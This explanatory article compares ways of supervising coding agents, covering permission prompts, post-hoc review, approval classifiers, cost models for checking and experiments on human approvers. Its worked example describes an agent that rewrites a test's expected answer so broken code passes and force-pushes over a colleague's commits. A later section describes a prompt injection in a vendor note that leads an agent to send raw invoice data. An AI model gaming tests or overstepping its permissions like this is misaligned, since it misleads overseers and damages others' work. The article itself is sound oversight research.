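# How to Supervise Coding Agents: Approving Every Action, Reviewing Afterwards, or Checking Selectively

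## What a coding agent does and three ways to supervise it

A coding agent is a language model that carries out programming tasks by itself. It reads and edits files, runs commands, reads the output and continues until it finishes or the user stops it. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Cursor and GitHub Copilot are widely used examples. An agent on a developer's own computer usually has the developer's privileges, so it can delete any file and read any password or key that the developer can. Anyone who uses an agent has to decide how closely to supervise it.

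Some developers approve each of a coding agent's actions before it runs, some let the agent run and correct the result afterwards, and others check selected actions and let the rest through. These three styles differ in how often they interrupt the user, how much trust they require, and what it takes to recover from the agent's mistakes. Correcting the result afterwards interrupts the user least and requires the most trust, and much of the disagreement about supervision is over when that is acceptable.

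### The agent loop

The model inside a coding agent produces only text. It cannot open a file or start a program. A separate program around it, the harness, does those things on its behalf. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a study of how agents damage and leak users' files, describe a cycle common to the major products:

1. The user starts the agent in a project folder and types a request. The harness sends the request to the model, which also receives descriptions of the tools it can use.
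2. The model answers with a tool call, a structured piece of text that names one action: read this file, replace these lines, run this shell command.
3. The harness decides whether the call may run. It can execute the call, refuse it, or show the user a permission prompt, a question that holds up the action until the user answers.
4. The harness executes the call on the user's machine.
5. The harness feeds the result (the file's contents, the command's output, an error message) back to the model, which then produces its next tool call.

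A session can go through hundreds of these rounds. Any check made before an action runs has to happen at step 3, and how well the harness can determine the action's effect at that point depends on the kind of tool. The harness contains its own tools for reading and editing files, so it can identify the file a call will touch and apply a rule to that file. A shell command is harder to judge because it arrives as a line of text that may start any program on the machine, and the text does not reliably reveal the effect. For example, Zhong and colleagues note that blocking the standard delete command, `rm`, does not block the same deletion written in Python.

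### When the human check happens

A user who approves every action checks each one before it runs. In practice, "every action" means every consequential one, since harnesses generally let the agent read project files without asking. A user who reviews afterwards waits until the agent has stopped, then inspects the changes and corrects or discards them. This is also called post-hoc correction. With selective checking, most actions run freely, and the ones to check may be chosen by a fixed rule, a program, the agent itself when it stops to ask a question, or a user who watches the session and steps in.

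Several product features change how an agent's actions are checked or restricted. With plan approval, the agent studies the project and proposes a plan, then makes no edits until the user accepts it. An allow rule is a standing permission for a named kind of command, such as running the test suite. A sandbox limits which files, networks and systems the agent's commands can reach, regardless of who approved them. Bypass mode turns off permission prompts, though Anthropic keeps a few exceptions, such as commands that would delete the user's home folder. An approval classifier is a model that allows or blocks each action in the user's place, so under selective checking a human may not look at any action before it runs.

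Users combine these methods. In Claude Code, for instance, a user can approve a plan and then choose from the same menu whether to confirm each edit by hand or leave approvals to the classifier.

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng and colleagues define a finer scale for agents in general, with five levels based on the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator does the planning and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent and can take over at any moment. A consultant gives feedback and direction while the agent plans and executes. Approver and observer are the roles at the two highest levels of autonomy. An approver on this scale is therefore different from a user who approves every action, because Feng and colleagues describe an agent that must consult its user before each action as having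 low autonomy, however capable it is. Their main argument is that developers choose how much an agent does alone, and that this choice is separate from how much the agent could do.

### One task, supervised three ways

Suppose a test of some date-handling code fails. The developer asks the agent to fix the code, install a package the fix needs, and push the result to a branch (a separate line of work in the version-control system Git) that a colleague also uses. The agent makes three mistakes. It changes the test's expected answer so that the broken code passes, a behavior Zhong and colleagues found in several public reports. It installs the wrong package, whose name differs from the right one by one letter. Finally, the server refuses the push because the colleague has added newer commits, and the agent forces it, overwriting those commits.

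In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent can read the files without asking, but it needs approval to run the test, make the edit, install the package, run the test again, commit, push and force-push. That makes seven prompts for a small job, or five if the developer has an allow rule for the test command. The developer can see every mistake before it takes effect: the altered answer in the proposed edit, the misspelled name in the install command, and the word "force" in the last push. But the developer may miss them, because these three prompts look much like the harmless ones around them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of prompts.

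If the developer reviews afterwards instead, the agent works without interruption and the developer comes back to a finished branch. The altered test shows up in the list of changes and takes a minute to fix. The wrong package also shows up, as one new line in the project's list of dependencies, but any script that came with it has already run with the developer's privileges, and deleting the line will not undo what the script did. The missing commits may not show up. The colleague may well discover the loss first, and recovery then depends on somebody still having a copy.

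In selective checking, which actions a person checks depends on what selects them. Codex asks for approval when an action would go outside its sandbox. By default it edits files and runs routine commands inside the project folder without asking, so the altered test brings no prompt and is left for code review. Codex does ask before installing a package or pushing a branch, because both need the internet. It also asks before making the commit, under the rules in OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, which make the folder where Git keeps its records read-only to commands in the sandbox.

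In Claude Code's auto mode, the edit also runs without a prompt, and the commands go to an approval classifier. Anthropic's published defaults allow the classifier to permit installing packages that the project already declares and ordinary pushes to nearly any branch of the same repository. They list forced pushes as blocked. The misspelled package is on neither list because the project never declared it, so the classifier has to judge it from context. The developer might see no prompts during the whole task. When the classifier blocks the forced push, the model receives the reason and can try another approach. Prompts resume only after three blocks in a row or twenty in total. The developer can still permit the push, but the message has to name the branch, so a general "you can force-push" is not enough.

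### Approving an action and reviewing the code

Of the three mistakes, only the altered test was entirely in the code. The other two did their damage elsewhere. Because a command can delete data or expose a secret without changing the code, action approval (judging what the agent is about to do) needs to be distinguished from code review (reading and testing the changes it made).

Zhong and colleagues describe a case that defeats both checks. An agent runs `cargo build`, the standard command for compiling a Rust program, on a project with a malicious dependency. The dependency's build script silently reads the user's SSH key, a file that grants access to other machines, and changes the user's command-line settings. A reviewer who reads every line the agent wrote would miss this because the agent didn't write the script. A user who approves each action would miss it too, because the prompt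 shows an ordinary build command that any experienced developer would accept. A sandbox that keeps the key out of reach would help, as would a record of which files the command touched.

Conversely, a user can approve forty actions, each of them safe, and end up with a program that gives wrong answers. Approving a test run doesn't mean the user has judged whether the tests are any good.

"Reviewing afterwards" can mean more than one thing, but most developers use it to mean code review, which covers only harm that leaves a trace in the code. Whether that is enough depends on what else the agent could reach. An agent in a container with no credentials or network access can do little that the changed files don't show, but the same agent on a laptop with access to a production database can do a lot that they don't show.

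Approval classifiers overlap slightly with reviewing afterwards, since some of their rules exist to protect code review. Anthropic's classifier blocks the agent from merging changes that no human has approved, from approving its own changes, and from disabling or force-passing a test that guards a security feature. The rule about tests does not cover a weakened test of date handling.

### What the products do by default

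The table gives the behaviour a new user meets in an interactive session without changing any setting.

| Product | Runs without a prompt | Brings a prompt or a refusal | Recorded by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Edits in the project folder; commands that the approval classifier clears | Actions the classifier blocks; actions for which the user has set an "ask" rule | Anthropic, November 2026 |
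| Codex | Edits and routine commands in the project folder | Internet access; anything beyond the project folder | OpenAI, September 2026 |
| Cursor | Edits inside and outside the project; commands that work within the sandbox | Commands that fail in the sandbox, which the user can rerun outside it | Zhong and colleagues, 2026 |
| GitHub Copilot in VS Code | Commands that its built-in rules allow | Edits to project files; its own file tools refuse files outside the project | Zhong and colleagues, 2026 |

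The Codex row follows OpenAI's *权限* ("Permissions"), which recommends this mode, "Ask for approval", as the starting point for most tasks. In June OpenAI also recommended read-only access for folders without version control, where a bad edit is harder to undo. The Cursor and Copilot rows may be out of date because they rely on reports that Zhong and colleagues collected up to March 2026. Their entry for Claude Code still says the harness asks before each write to a project file, which is no longer the default for new users.

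Until 14 August 2026, Claude Code asked by default before running commands or editing files. From that date, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans opened in auto mode, as Hall (2026) reported in *PSA* that day. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026), auto mode stayed optional on the Enterprise plan, the programming interface, and the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Administrators there were to have about a month to review it.

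Those exceptions have since gone. Anthropic now describes auto mode as the starting mode for terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan and provider, from Claude Code version 2.1.283. Some sessions still start in manual mode, including scripted runs and sessions in organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for American health-privacy law. In scripted runs, nobody is present to answer, and the harness denies any call that needs approval unless a rule or another program has cleared it. On 22 October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps the following week, again on the Pro, Max and Team plans. It is unclear whether that rollout is complete.

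OpenAI made a similar change the same month. According to the blog post *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026), the Codex release of 20 August removed a policy called "untrusted", which asked the user before running any command that changes something, even inside the sandbox. Users who want that checkpoint back can write rules that force a prompt for named commands, such as any push. Users can therefore still approve every action in both products, but they have to choose this in Claude Code and write their own rules for it in Codex.

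### Why developers prefer one style or another

Some developers want to approve each step. In the forum thread *How to get Codex to ask for approval before making any changes*, a user asks for a setting that would require consent for each code change. When somebody suggests plan mode, the user replies that it is a separate thing. A plan only describes what the agent intends to do, and the user wanted to see the edits. Step-by-step control also suits work where one wrong action could do serious damage. Feng and colleagues recommend their lowest level of autonomy for high-stakes work that demands expertise, partly because it keeps clear who is responsible for the result. Anthropic argues against routine approval prompts but still advises users to review the agent's actions themselves before high-stakes changes to production systems.

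The case for reviewing afterwards is that a developer who must confirm every small step hasn't delegated much, and that a finished change is easier to judge as a whole than in pieces. Version control also makes mistakes in the code easy to reverse, provided the user prepares. OpenAI advises working on a separate branch, starting from a clean state and committing often, so that the user can roll back in small increments. Nuro, one of the customers Anthropic cites, runs research agents overnight in auto mode. An approval classifier checks the agents' actions as they work, and engineers review only the finished changes, in the morning.

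Those who favour selective checking mostly argue that the alternatives fail in practice. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes from answering many prompts. It also argues against the usual ways of avoiding those prompts, because sandboxes need constant configuration and bypass mode is unsafe in most situations. OpenAI's *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) makes much the same case for a separate reviewing agent, which answers requests at the sandbox boundary that would otherwise interrupt the user. Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code, uses auto mode exclusively and wrote that he "couldn't imagine going back to permission prompts", in a post quoted in Mint's *Anthropic turns Claude Code's auto mode on by default*.

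All of these people work for companies that sell coding agents, and an agent that stops less often is a more attractive product. Their argument may still be right, but this interest is a reason to want outside evidence. Vonk (2026), who has no such stake, writes in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* that he had moved all his work to auto mode two months before the change. He has reservations about making it the default because he chose the mode knowing what it did and accepted the blame if it went wrong, but a default also applies to people who never thought about it.

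## Theory: the cost of checking against the cost of repair

Whether an approval prompt is worth the interruption depends on how much harm it prevents and how much work that harm would take to repair. Developers rarely know these quantities for their own projects, but writing them down shows which ones matter most and which actions are easier to correct afterwards than to check beforehand.

### One action, with and without a prompt

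Take a single tool call. Let *p* be the chance that it is harmful and *L* the cost of repairing the harm once the call has run. If the harness runs the call without asking, the expected cost is *p* × *L*. If the harness shows a prompt, the user pays *c* for the check, whether or not the call is harmful. The user catches a harmful call with probability *d* and then pays *s*, the cost of correcting it before it runs. Otherwise the user misses it and pays *L* after all. The prompt lowers the expected cost when

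*p* × *d* × (*L* − *s*) > *c*

Suppose one call in 1,000 is harmful, a check takes 10 seconds, and correcting a call before it runs takes almost no time. If the user catches every harmful call, asking for approval saves time overall when repairing the harm would take more than 10,000 seconds, or about 2.8 hours. If the user catches only 13.6 percent, the rate found in an experiment with people who approve agents' actions, the break-even point rises to about 20 hours. The table gives the break-even repair time for other values, again with a 10-second check.

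| Chance that the call is harmful | User catches all harmful calls | User catches half | User catches 13.6 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 17 minutes | 33 minutes | 2 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 5.6 hours | 20 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 28 hours | 56 hours | 204 hours |

Most mistakes in code take far less time to fix than these figures. The altered test in the date-handling example took a minute to fix. For mistakes of that size, even a user who catches every one saves time by answering prompts only if more than one edit in six is wrong. A user who catches 13.6 percent would lose time even if every edit were wrong. When version control can undo the edits, reviewing them afterwards takes much less time than approving each one.

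Ten seconds may be too low for *c*. It covers reading and answering the prompt, but the user also has to get back to the interrupted work, and the agent may sit idle while the user is away. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), a mathematical model of agents that share one person's attention, counts these separately. Each unfinished task adds a penalty in every period, and the penalty is larger if the task is urgent. Notifying the person and getting an answer carry separate penalties, so a question that the agent withdraws before anyone answers still incurs the one for notification. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) also varies the penalty per question, adding more for requests that demand a lot of the user or have little value. Similarly, *c* should be lower for a prompt about a one-word command than for one about a long shell script.

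Correcting a call before it runs also takes work. After a refusal, the agent usually looks for another way to reach its goal. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, refused several requests and then could not tell whether the agent's next approach still respected the intended boundary. Users also refuse harmless calls by mistake. If that happens once in 100 harmless calls and each mistake wastes two minutes, it adds 1.2 seconds to the average check.

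### Losses with no upper limit

*L* is an average over everything a harmful call might do, so a rare disaster can account for most of it. If 999 out of 1,000 harmful calls take five minutes to repair and the other destroys 10,000 hours of work, the average is about ten hours. A developer could use the agent for years and see only five-minute repairs, so an estimate of *L* based on past mistakes will probably be too low. If one call in 1,000 is harmful, an *L* of ten hours justifies prompting a checker who catches every harmful call, but not one who catches 13.6 percent of them.

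If the possible loss has no upper limit, the expected loss may have none either. The condition then holds for any prompt that has some chance of catching the harm, however slow or tedious the prompt is. But approving every action still leaves an unlimited expected loss, because the user misses some harmful calls and any share of an unlimited loss is unlimited. A user who catches 13.6 percent leaves 86.4 percent of the expected loss in place. Limiting what the agent can reach helps more, and a tested backup caps *L*. The argument for prompts also applies only to calls that could cause such a loss, so it doesn't justify a prompt before an edit to a tracked file.

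The person who saves the ten seconds by skipping a check may not be the one who has to repair the damage. In the date-handling example, the forced push destroyed a colleague's commits. A developer who counts only their own time will check too few actions that can damage other people's work.

### Running, asking or refusing

A harness can also refuse a call without asking anyone. Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, worked out when a program should act, ask or do nothing. His example was LookOut, a Microsoft research system that read the email a user had open and offered to schedule meetings. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted this help. Horvitz assigned a value to each of the four combinations of whether the program acts and whether the user wants it to. He then set the expected values of acting and not acting equal to find the probability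 above which acting has the higher expected value.

Asking usually has a lower value than acting when the user wants the action, because the question was unnecessary, and a higher value when the user doesn't want it. Adding this option therefore gives two thresholds. The program does nothing below the lower one, asks between them, and acts above the upper one.

For a coding agent, let *q* be the chance that the user would want the call, and *B* the value of the call if so. Assume for the moment that the user always answers correctly. Running the call without asking has an expected loss of (1 − *q*) × *L*, refusing it has an expected loss of *q* × *B*, and asking loses *c*. Asking is then the best choice when *q* lies between *c*/*B* and 1 − *c*/*L*, and the upper limit is the break-even condition again. If a check takes 10 seconds, the call would save 10 minutes, and the repair would take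 10,000 seconds, the harness should ask whenever *q* is between 1.7 and 99.9 percent.

The result changes if the user often misses harmful calls. Suppose one call in 1,000 would cause a loss of 1,000 hours, and the user catches 13.6 percent of such calls. Asking leaves an expected loss of about 52 minutes per call, while refusing loses about ten minutes. The harness should therefore refuse, although it should ask if the user catches every harmful call. This is the argument for blocking a few kinds of command outright, as Anthropic's classifier does by default with forced pushes.

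Horvitz also let the values change with the user's attention. An unwanted action is more disruptive when the user is absorbed in another task, so the program should be more certain before it acts. He measured how long people read a message before they opened the scheduling tools, and used the results to delay LookOut's offers. However, a wrong guess by LookOut was a small nuisance, and the user could close a calendar window. His account also covers only one decision at a time. In a long task, an unnoticed error can spoil the steps after it, so the value of a check depends on when the last one was.

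### Zhou and colleagues' model of a long task

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, extended this reasoning to tasks with many steps. They began by watching eight people supervise agents in 40 trials of non-programming tasks, such as booking travel, filling a shopping cart and editing images. Most participants followed a pattern that Zhou and colleagues call confirm, diagnose, correct, redo. These participants compared the result with what they had wanted. If it was wrong, they went through the agent's steps from the beginning to find the first error, then told the agent how to fix it, and the agent repeated the work from that step onward. All 40 trials included confirmation, 35 went on to diagnosis and 33 reached a correction.

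The model needs five quantities for each step:

- the chance that the agent carries out the step correctly
- the time the user needs to confirm the result at that point
- the time the user needs to inspect the step during diagnosis
- the time the user needs to explain the correction
- the time the agent needs to redo the step

Suppose the user has verified everything up to step *i* and will check again at step *j*. Write V(*j*) for the lowest expected time still needed after a successful check at step *j*. The expected time from *i* to the end of the task is then

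T(*i*, *j*) = confirm(*j*) + P(no error from *i*+1 to *j*) × V(*j*) + Σ P(first error at *m*) × [diagnose(*i*+1 to *m*) + correct(*m*) + redo(*m* to *j*) + V(*m*−1)]

where the sum runs over every step *m* from *i*+1 to *j*. For example, suppose the last check was at step 4, the next is at step 10, and the first error is at step 7. The user finds a wrong result at step 10, inspects steps 5, 6 and 7, and explains the mistake. The agent redoes steps 7 to 10. Step 6 becomes the last verified step, and the calculation continues from there. The formula leaves out the time the agent takes to run each step for the first time, which is the same under any schedule.

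Zhou and colleagues use dynamic programming to place the checks. Their algorithm works backwards from the final check, which always follows the last step. For each earlier step, it compares every possible next check and keeps the one with the lowest expected time. They leave out the time spent explaining corrections, because the user has to explain each error no matter when it is found. If a correction changes the agent's plan, the algorithm runs again on the remaining steps.

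One test of the algorithm simulated an image-editing task of 16 steps, in which a confirmation took 10 seconds, inspecting a step took 3 and redoing it took 10. When the agent got each step right 70 percent of the time or less, the algorithm placed a check after nearly every step. The number of checks fell quickly once accuracy passed 80 percent, and at 99 percent only the final check remained. In another run, four steps in the middle were less reliable than the rest, and the algorithm placed checks closer together there.

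Zhou and colleagues also compared the schedule with a simpler strategy in which each step has the same random chance of a check. They varied that chance from about one check per task to a check at every step and simulated 5,000 runs for each setting. Very few checks led to long repairs, and very many took up too much time in confirmations. The algorithm's schedule did slightly better than the best random strategy in all three task types, as expected, since the simulated users and agents followed the same assumptions and numbers that the algorithm used. The margin was small even though the best random strategy had about as many checks as the schedule, so most of the benefit came from the number of checks and only a little from their exact placement. They then tested the schedule with 48 people.

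### How far apart to space the checks

A simpler formula gives a good approximation when all steps are alike. Suppose the user checks every *k* steps, each step has a chance *p* of introducing an error, and redoing a step takes time *r*. Spread over the steps, the checks cost *c*/*k* each. An error falls on average halfway between two checks, so the agent has to redo about *k*/2 steps, which adds *p* × *r* × *k*/2 per step. The sum of these two costs is lowest when

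*k* = √(2*c* / (*p* × *r*))

If a check takes 30 seconds, redoing a step takes 20 seconds and 2 percent of steps contain an error, the best spacing between checks is about 12 steps. Supervision and rework then take about 5 seconds per step, compared with just over 30 if the developer checks every step. With a spacing of 6 or 24 steps, they take about 6 seconds, so a developer who misjudges the best spacing by a factor of two loses only about a second per step. Because the best spacing is inversely proportional to the square root of the error rate, an agent with a quarter as many errors needs half as many checks.

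J. W. Young derived the formula in 1974 to decide how often a long computation should save its state in case the machine fails. *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2024) gives a short version of the derivation. A machine that fails once an hour and takes a second to save wastes the least time by saving every 1.4 minutes.

The best spacing between checks also depends on how much the agent has to redo when a check fails. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, analyse a policy that discards everything since the last successful check, much as a developer might return to the last good commit. The factor of 2 then disappears, and the best *k* is roughly √(*c* / (*p* × *r*)). With the numbers above, their exact formula gives about 8 steps. They tested it on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with chains of 16 arithmetic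 steps, of which the model got about 5 percent wrong. When a check cost as much as 1, 4 or 16 calls to the model, the cheapest of the spacings they tried was 4, 8 or 16 steps respectively, as the formula had predicted. A program that never made a mistake did the checking.

In Zhou and colleagues' model the user waits while the agent redoes its work, so the agent's time counts in full. A developer who is asleep or busy with something else loses much less. If redoing a step takes the equivalent of 2 seconds of such a developer's time, the best spacing in the example rises from 12 steps to 39. That favours reviewing afterwards for overnight runs, as long as the agent can redo anything it is able to do.

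Reviewing a long stretch of work also takes longer than reviewing a short one. If a check takes some fixed time plus a few seconds for each step since the last check, those per-step seconds add up to the same total under every schedule, so they don't affect the best spacing. Only the fixed part, such as the time to stop other work and remember what the agent was doing, is a reason to check less often. If 10 of the 30 seconds are fixed and the rest grows with the number of steps, the best spacing falls from 12 steps to 7. Zhao and colleagues show that when all of the checking time grows in proportion to the number of steps, the user should check after every step.

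### Errors that are not independent

The spacing formula assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every step. Even in Zhao and colleagues' arithmetic task, however, the error rate varied sharply from one point in the chain to another. They prove that if errors depend on earlier steps but the chance of one always stays between two bounds, the expected cost stays between the costs at those bounds.

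In programming, the bounds may be far apart. An agent that misread the request will probably misread it again when it redoes the work, unless the user finds and explains the misunderstanding. Checks should then come early, right after the agent interprets the request. This is one reason to approve a plan even if the user lets the rest of the task run.

One experiment seems to favour frequent checks much more strongly, but it provides little evidence about a developer who reviews afterwards and can still fix the result. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) measured what share of false numbers reached the end of a chain of AI agents. Without checks, 60.7 percent did. A single check at the end left 58.4 percent, and a check after every handoff left 16.2 percent. However, the check at the end could only detect errors, while those between the agents also passed on corrections. Even then, the next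 agent failed to use the correct number in 87 of the 266 cases in which a check caught a false one.

### Checks that miss errors

Zhou and colleagues assume that a task has clearly right and wrong results, and that a successful check proves all earlier steps correct. But in 5 of the 40 trials, their participants missed an error, partly because it was unclear whether a slightly more expensive hotel in a better location counted as a mistake.

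A permission prompt can be even harder to judge. Zhong and colleagues found 31 reports of uninformative prompts. One prompt was for `python3 setup.py`, a command that looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains.

More checks of the same action can make up for weak ones, but only if their mistakes are independent. By Zhao and colleagues' formula for this case, catching 90 percent of harmful actions would take 16 independent checks that each detect 13.6 percent. Showing the same prompt to the same person 16 times would catch far fewer, since whatever the person overlooked the first time is still easy to overlook.

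Missed errors also get into saved states. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (Aupy, Benoit and colleagues, 2013) studies errors in supercomputers that cause no immediate failure. By the time someone notices such an error, the latest saved state may already contain it. A system that keeps only a few states may have no good one left and have to start over. When saving takes less time than checking, the paper considers making several saves for each check. That suits coding agents, since a commit takes a second and a review takes minutes.

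Aupy and colleagues also prove that discovering an error late does not change how often the system should save, as long as it keeps every state and can tell when the error occurred. Saxena and colleagues conclude instead that the interval between saves should be slightly longer than the delay before discovery. But their formula counts the delay only in whole intervals, so any delay shorter than an interval counts as zero. This makes Aupy and colleagues' result more convincing. Both groups advise keeping more than one saved state.

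### Work that the agent cannot redo

In the models of long tasks, every error can be fixed in a finite time by finding it and redoing the work. Redoing the work can't undo a sent email or a leaked password. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They suggest counting money, risk and emotional toll as well as the time to redo a step, and propose mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

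Evenly spaced checks don't work for these actions, because a check ten steps later comes too late. The break-even condition for a single action applies to them, and the spacing formula applies to the rest of the task. An agent might edit and test code for 40 steps without a check but still have to stop for one before it publishes a package.

### Attention that runs out

So far we have assumed that each prompt has the same chance of catching a harmful action, however many came before it. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang and Rosewarne, 2026) drops this assumption for AI systems that either decide a case themselves or pass it to a human expert. Its method models the expert's accuracy as changing with workload, and it outperformed existing methods, which treat accuracy as constant, on several datasets.

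Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, applied the idea to coding agents by simulating a reviewer who catches every dangerous action up to a certain number of prompts. After that, the detection rate falls by two percentage points with each further prompt until it reaches 20 percent. A program scored 125 agent actions for risk and passed the riskier ones to this reviewer. With a capacity of 25 prompts, 57 percent of the dangerous actions got through when the reviewer saw every action, compared with 42 percent when the reviewer saw the riskiest 64 percent. A reviewer with a capacity of 50 did best when shown 72 percent of the actions.

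These figures do not describe a real person. Turan chose the fatigue curve, and he says that the advantage of a middle rate follows from it. His actions were also deliberately difficult, which is why so many dangerous ones got through at every setting. But if attention does decline with each prompt, the break-even condition leaves out the effect of a prompt on later reviews. With Turan's curve, an extra prompt early in a long session lowers the expected number of harmful actions caught by as much as replacing a fresh reviewer with an exhausted one for a single later prompt. If each later prompt guards against an expected loss of 10 seconds (one chance in 1,000 of a 10,000-second repair), the extra prompt adds 8 seconds of expected repair time to the 10 seconds it takes to review, for a total of 18.

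The best number of prompts depends on how quickly people tire of them. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), a study of how agents should ask for authorization, simulated several prompting policies in sessions of ten tasks. It assumed that each prompt makes the user more likely to approve the next. The ranking of the policies changed with the assumed rate of fatigue, and fewer prompts helped only if the remaining prompts covered the dangerous actions.

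## Experiments on people who approve agents' actions

The idea of approval fatigue comes from research on security warnings. Researchers found that people pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it, an effect they call habituation. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues studied this effect with brain scans, eye tracking and field experiments in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018). *Let the Agent Do It?* cites that paper to explain why a prompt does not guarantee attention.

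Besides being repetitive, approval prompts can be hard to understand. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, cite a 2012 study of Android phones in which few users noticed or understood the permissions an app asked for when they installed it. Showing fewer prompts may help users who have stopped reading them, but it doesn't help those who can't tell what a shell command will do.

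### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic published an experiment on permission prompts in August 2026. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 testers for what they knew only as a coding study. They worked in a test environment and answered the agent's permission prompts. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a plainly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the prompt never ran anything dangerous. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behavior the study measured.

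Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused the command. Anthropic's approval classifier blocked 937 (89 percent) of the same commands. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed 6 that testers refused.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
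| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If every command had needed both the classifier's clearance and a tester's approval, 943 would have been stopped, compared with 937 using the classifier alone. Adding human approval would therefore have raised the share of commands stopped by 0.6 percentage points.

The testers were an even weaker second check than their overall refusal rate would imply. They refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, but would have refused about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's. Both apparently had trouble with some of the same commands.

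The table also suggests that a harness should block a command the classifier flags instead of asking a person to approve it. If the harness had asked the testers about all 937 flagged commands and they had answered as they did in the study, 800 would have run. A prompt that included the classifier's reasons might have led to more refusals, but the experiment didn't test this.

Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. If one call in 1,000 is harmful and a check takes 10 seconds, checking every call saves time only when a harmful call would take more than about 16 hours to repair at the early refusal rate, or about 56 hours at the later one.

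However, fatigue explains only a small part of the failures. Even early in a session, testers approved about 83 percent of the dangerous commands, compared with 86 percent overall, so shorter sessions alone would not have made them reliable. Turan's simulated reviewer catches 20 percent even when exhausted, while these testers caught about 17 percent when fresh.

The size of the drop is also uncertain because Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized how many prompts came before the dangerous one. If it didn't, testers who approved quickly may have reached their fiftieth prompt sooner, and they may have been less careful from the start.

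### Would a careful engineer do better?

With 1,053 testers, chance has little effect on the main result. The detection rate for similar people under the same conditions is probably between 12 and 16 percent. It is much less clear how well those conditions match a developer's work.

Anthropic sells the classifier, commissioned the study and published it in the article that announced auto mode as the default. The article doesn't list the dangerous commands or give the number of different ones. If there were only a few, the classifier's 89 percent may depend heavily on which ones the study included. The article also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier refused in this experiment, which matters because a useless program that blocked every command would have caught all 1,053 dangerous ones.

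The testers had little reason to protect the test environment. Some may have read the command and approved it because they thought it could do no real damage there. The vendor recorded only approvals and refusals, so we can't tell those testers from people who never read the prompt. But people who know they are being evaluated may be more careful than usual. The testers' experience is also unclear. They are "paid professional testers" in Anthropic's text but "paid developers" in the chart caption, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduces on his blog.

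Each tester saw only one planted command, and the danger was clear from the command itself. The misspelled package in the date-handling example would be harder to notice because the install command looks normal. A forced push can be harmless on a branch nobody else uses. The experiment therefore can't show how often people or the classifier would catch mistakes whose danger depends on the project.

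Anthropic's result is good evidence that people usually approve even a plainly dangerous command when they answer many prompts on work in which they have no stake. It does not give a detection rate for a careful engineer on a production system, who knows what the commands affect, would have to deal with the damage, and may see only a few prompts a day. Suppose this engineer caught half of the harmful commands that the classifier missed. Human approval would then raise the share of harmful commands caught by 5.5 percentage points instead of 0.6. If one call in 1,000 were harmful and each check took 10 seconds, approval would save time when the average repair took more than about 50 hours, compared with nearly 490 hours for Anthropic's testers. Recovering from the loss of a production database could easily take more than 50 hours, so approving actions that risk such a loss by hand may be worthwhile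 even with a classifier in place.

However, people who review code carefully are not always this careful with prompts. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all generated code, 61 percent still often approved some type of action without close review.

### Showing what an action will do

Hossain and colleagues tested whether better information helps people refuse unsafe actions. They studied actions that look harmless alone but complete something the user has forbidden. In one example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the filename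 is ordinary, so nothing in the request reveals the problem.

The experiment had 80 unpaid volunteers, with 20 assigned to each of four kinds of prompt. Each volunteer judged six unsafe and six harmless requests involving email and calendars, cloud documents, or purchasing. The simplest prompt gave a short description of the action, and each of the others gave more help.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median decision time |
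|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The exact details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

In the invoice example, the last prompt explained that the attachment contained data from the raw invoice rows and that the agent was about to send it to the auditor. It did not say whether this broke the user's instructions. Volunteers approved fewer unsafe requests with this prompt than with the log, by 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but the difference could be due to chance (95 percent interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more). When a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, there were 7 unsafe approvals out of 30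 with each of the two prompts. Most of the improvement across the four prompts came from giving people the missing facts.

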